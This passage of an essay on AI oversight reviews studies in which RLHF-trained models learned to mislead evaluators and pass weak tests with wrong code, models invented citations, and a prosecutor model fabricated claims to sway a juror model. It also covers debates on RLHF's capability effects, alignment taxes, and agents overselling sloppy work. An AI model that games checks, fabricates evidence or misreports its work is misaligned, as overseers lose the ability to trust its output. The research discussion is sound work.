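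The programming reward resembled judge P. In a pilot study, evaluators ran an average of only 2.4 simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Its wrong programs later passed all three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves, which the policy had never seen. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on testing. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

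In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a simpler explanation for much of the result. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so they couldn't check the answers. Because the policy usually lacked the necessary information too, training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

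Chandna and colleagues repeated Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they used the new model with the original shortened stories, accuracy remained close to guessing, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. Wen and colleagues told them that they had shortened the stories deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the restriction.

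The correction supports part of the identity claim, since the policy was far more capable when the reward model could check the story. But the policy also received the full story, so the result can't show how much the better judge contributed. The question about persuasion also remains open, because the corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time and Chandna and colleagues didn't test whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

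*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a mild form of a similar problem in ordinary released models, whose developers hadn't tried to produce it. An answer with an invented reference looks as well sourced as one with a real reference until someone looks it up, and the human or AI raters who compare answers for training often don't.

### Doing the task and reporting on it

Suppose a model writes an analysis containing a persuasive error and adds, "I couldn't confirm the third step." That note may lead judge P to notice the error and reject the analysis, whereas P would accept the same analysis without the note. Training with P would therefore remove such admissions along with the plain errors, making the model more accurate on average but less honest about its remaining mistakes.

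Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied an extreme case of rewarding persuasion. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor in criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. It had three turns to convince a larger model acting as a juror, and its reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When jurors began at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points over 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

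The same Qwen model served as both the juror and the auditor that counted fabrications. As a juror, it rewarded arguments that contained fabrications, but as an auditor it identified many of them when asked to compare the claims with the evidence. A developer may therefore get better oversight from a judge by asking it a different question, without making it more capable. The exact counts are uncertain, however, because the auditor may have missed some fabrications or wrongly flagged other claims.

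Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutor whether its fabricated claims were true. Fabrications from later in training were more obvious, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given fabrication. They did even worse when asked during the trial, while acting as prosecutor. The model had become better at its task but less able to give an honest account of the evidence, so some of its false claims were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

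Training the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably stop it from making them. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations, and penalties in the reward. Performance and honesty seem to need separate rewards, at least when the main reward is for winning an argument.

### Whether safety researchers should work on rewards

If better oversight and better capability training were exactly the same thing, companies would develop scalable oversight for their own products, and safety researchers who helped would mainly be speeding up AI progress. Researchers have already had this argument about RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

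He argued that researchers learn more about a method's deeper failures by building it than by predicting them. Debate and recursive reward modelling also depend on learning from an expensive supervisor, so someone had to make the basic version work first. He didn't think RLHF had accelerated AI much, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He thought holding it back might even have been harmful if people had underestimated AI for longer and then raced to catch up.

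Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the success came mainly from a free and convenient chat interface and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

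The closest available comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano said side-by-side tests showed a real but modest improvement, but other commenters pointed out that the models might also differ in their training data. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that supervised training wasn't good enough for a product. The chatbot behaved erratically and had apparently launched without RLHF, though that account of its training was an outsider's guess.

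Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about size than it first seemed, though nobody measured any of the effects they estimated. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the money would speed up its arrival perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment would. In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

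Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently can matter a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but doing something sooner can increase the harm as well as the benefits. If a few months' head start is valuable for safety research, it may also be valuable to a company racing its competitors.

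Christiano favoured RLHF work on rare but serious failures, on questions that supervisors can't judge and for which no other feedback exists, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. All of these concern the errors that judge P accepts. He didn't claim that all RLHF work helps safety. An improvement that only helps a judge reject plainly wrong answers faster would be much harder to justify on safety grounds.

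### What companies would pay for

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) gives a useful way to predict which oversight work companies will do. An alignment tax is the worse performance, extra money and effort, or later release that results from making a model behave as people intend. Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a safer model has to write two answers and pick the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100%.

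Companies have good reason to pay for oversight when it works as a reward, because it can improve a model's performance, making the "performance tax" negative. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. A more accurate reward can soon pay for itself where customers notice bad work quickly, such as software that crashes or a report that leaves out half of what they asked for.

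An independent audit has less commercial appeal. In the earlier example, keeping judge Q out of training lowers the model's correctness by about 4 points, and a real audit also takes experts' time and can delay a release. Customers may never notice the difference, because they are least likely to find persuasive errors. Leike warned that in a competitive market even a 10% loss in performance could drive customers away. A company under that pressure would be inclined to use every good judge as a reward.

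He thought such costs matter less when AI systems do alignment research, since they aren't competing for customers. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises that to only 11%. A developer might be able to use slow, heavily audited models for safety work even if it couldn't sell them. But this assumes the tax doesn't grow with each generation, and delay would still be a problem if capabilities advanced faster than safety research. *Three kinds of competitiveness*, from the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar distinction. It rates training AI to have human values as strong on performance but probably slow to get right.

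Greenblatt considers how companies might stop AI agents from producing sloppy work and overselling it. They could collect better labels for commercially important tasks, or concentrate on metrics that are easy to check. Neither would help much with safety research that is hard to check. They could also develop oversight methods for tasks on which people mostly agree, which would help with some safety research but wouldn't make it safe to hand the rest over to AI. Finally, they could find general ways to make good behaviour carry over to new tasks. He thinks this might largely solve the problem, unless the models are scheming.

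He expects commercial incentives to help, possibly a lot, but not to produce models that people can trust with confusing conceptual questions, such as how to align AI systems far more capable than humans. Customers have little need for such work, and a wrong answer might not harm the company until much later. Hubinger thinks developers haven't yet faced the hard version of the oversight problem, because people can still check what current models do by reading their work, with some help when it is long. A method built for today's products could succeed commercially without being tested on errors that its users can't recognise.

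Greenblatt therefore suggests that safety researchers concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check and leave ordinary software engineering mistakes to the companies. Fixing those mistakes would partly help AI companies succeed, which he thinks is generally harmful. He also sees promise in persuading companies to move some effort from raw capability to reducing sloppiness, since they already have commercial reasons to do so. But he isn't confident about which problems to leave to the companies. They may fail to fix even the problems that cost them money, and safety researchers who waited for them would then have to rely on the same sloppy models.
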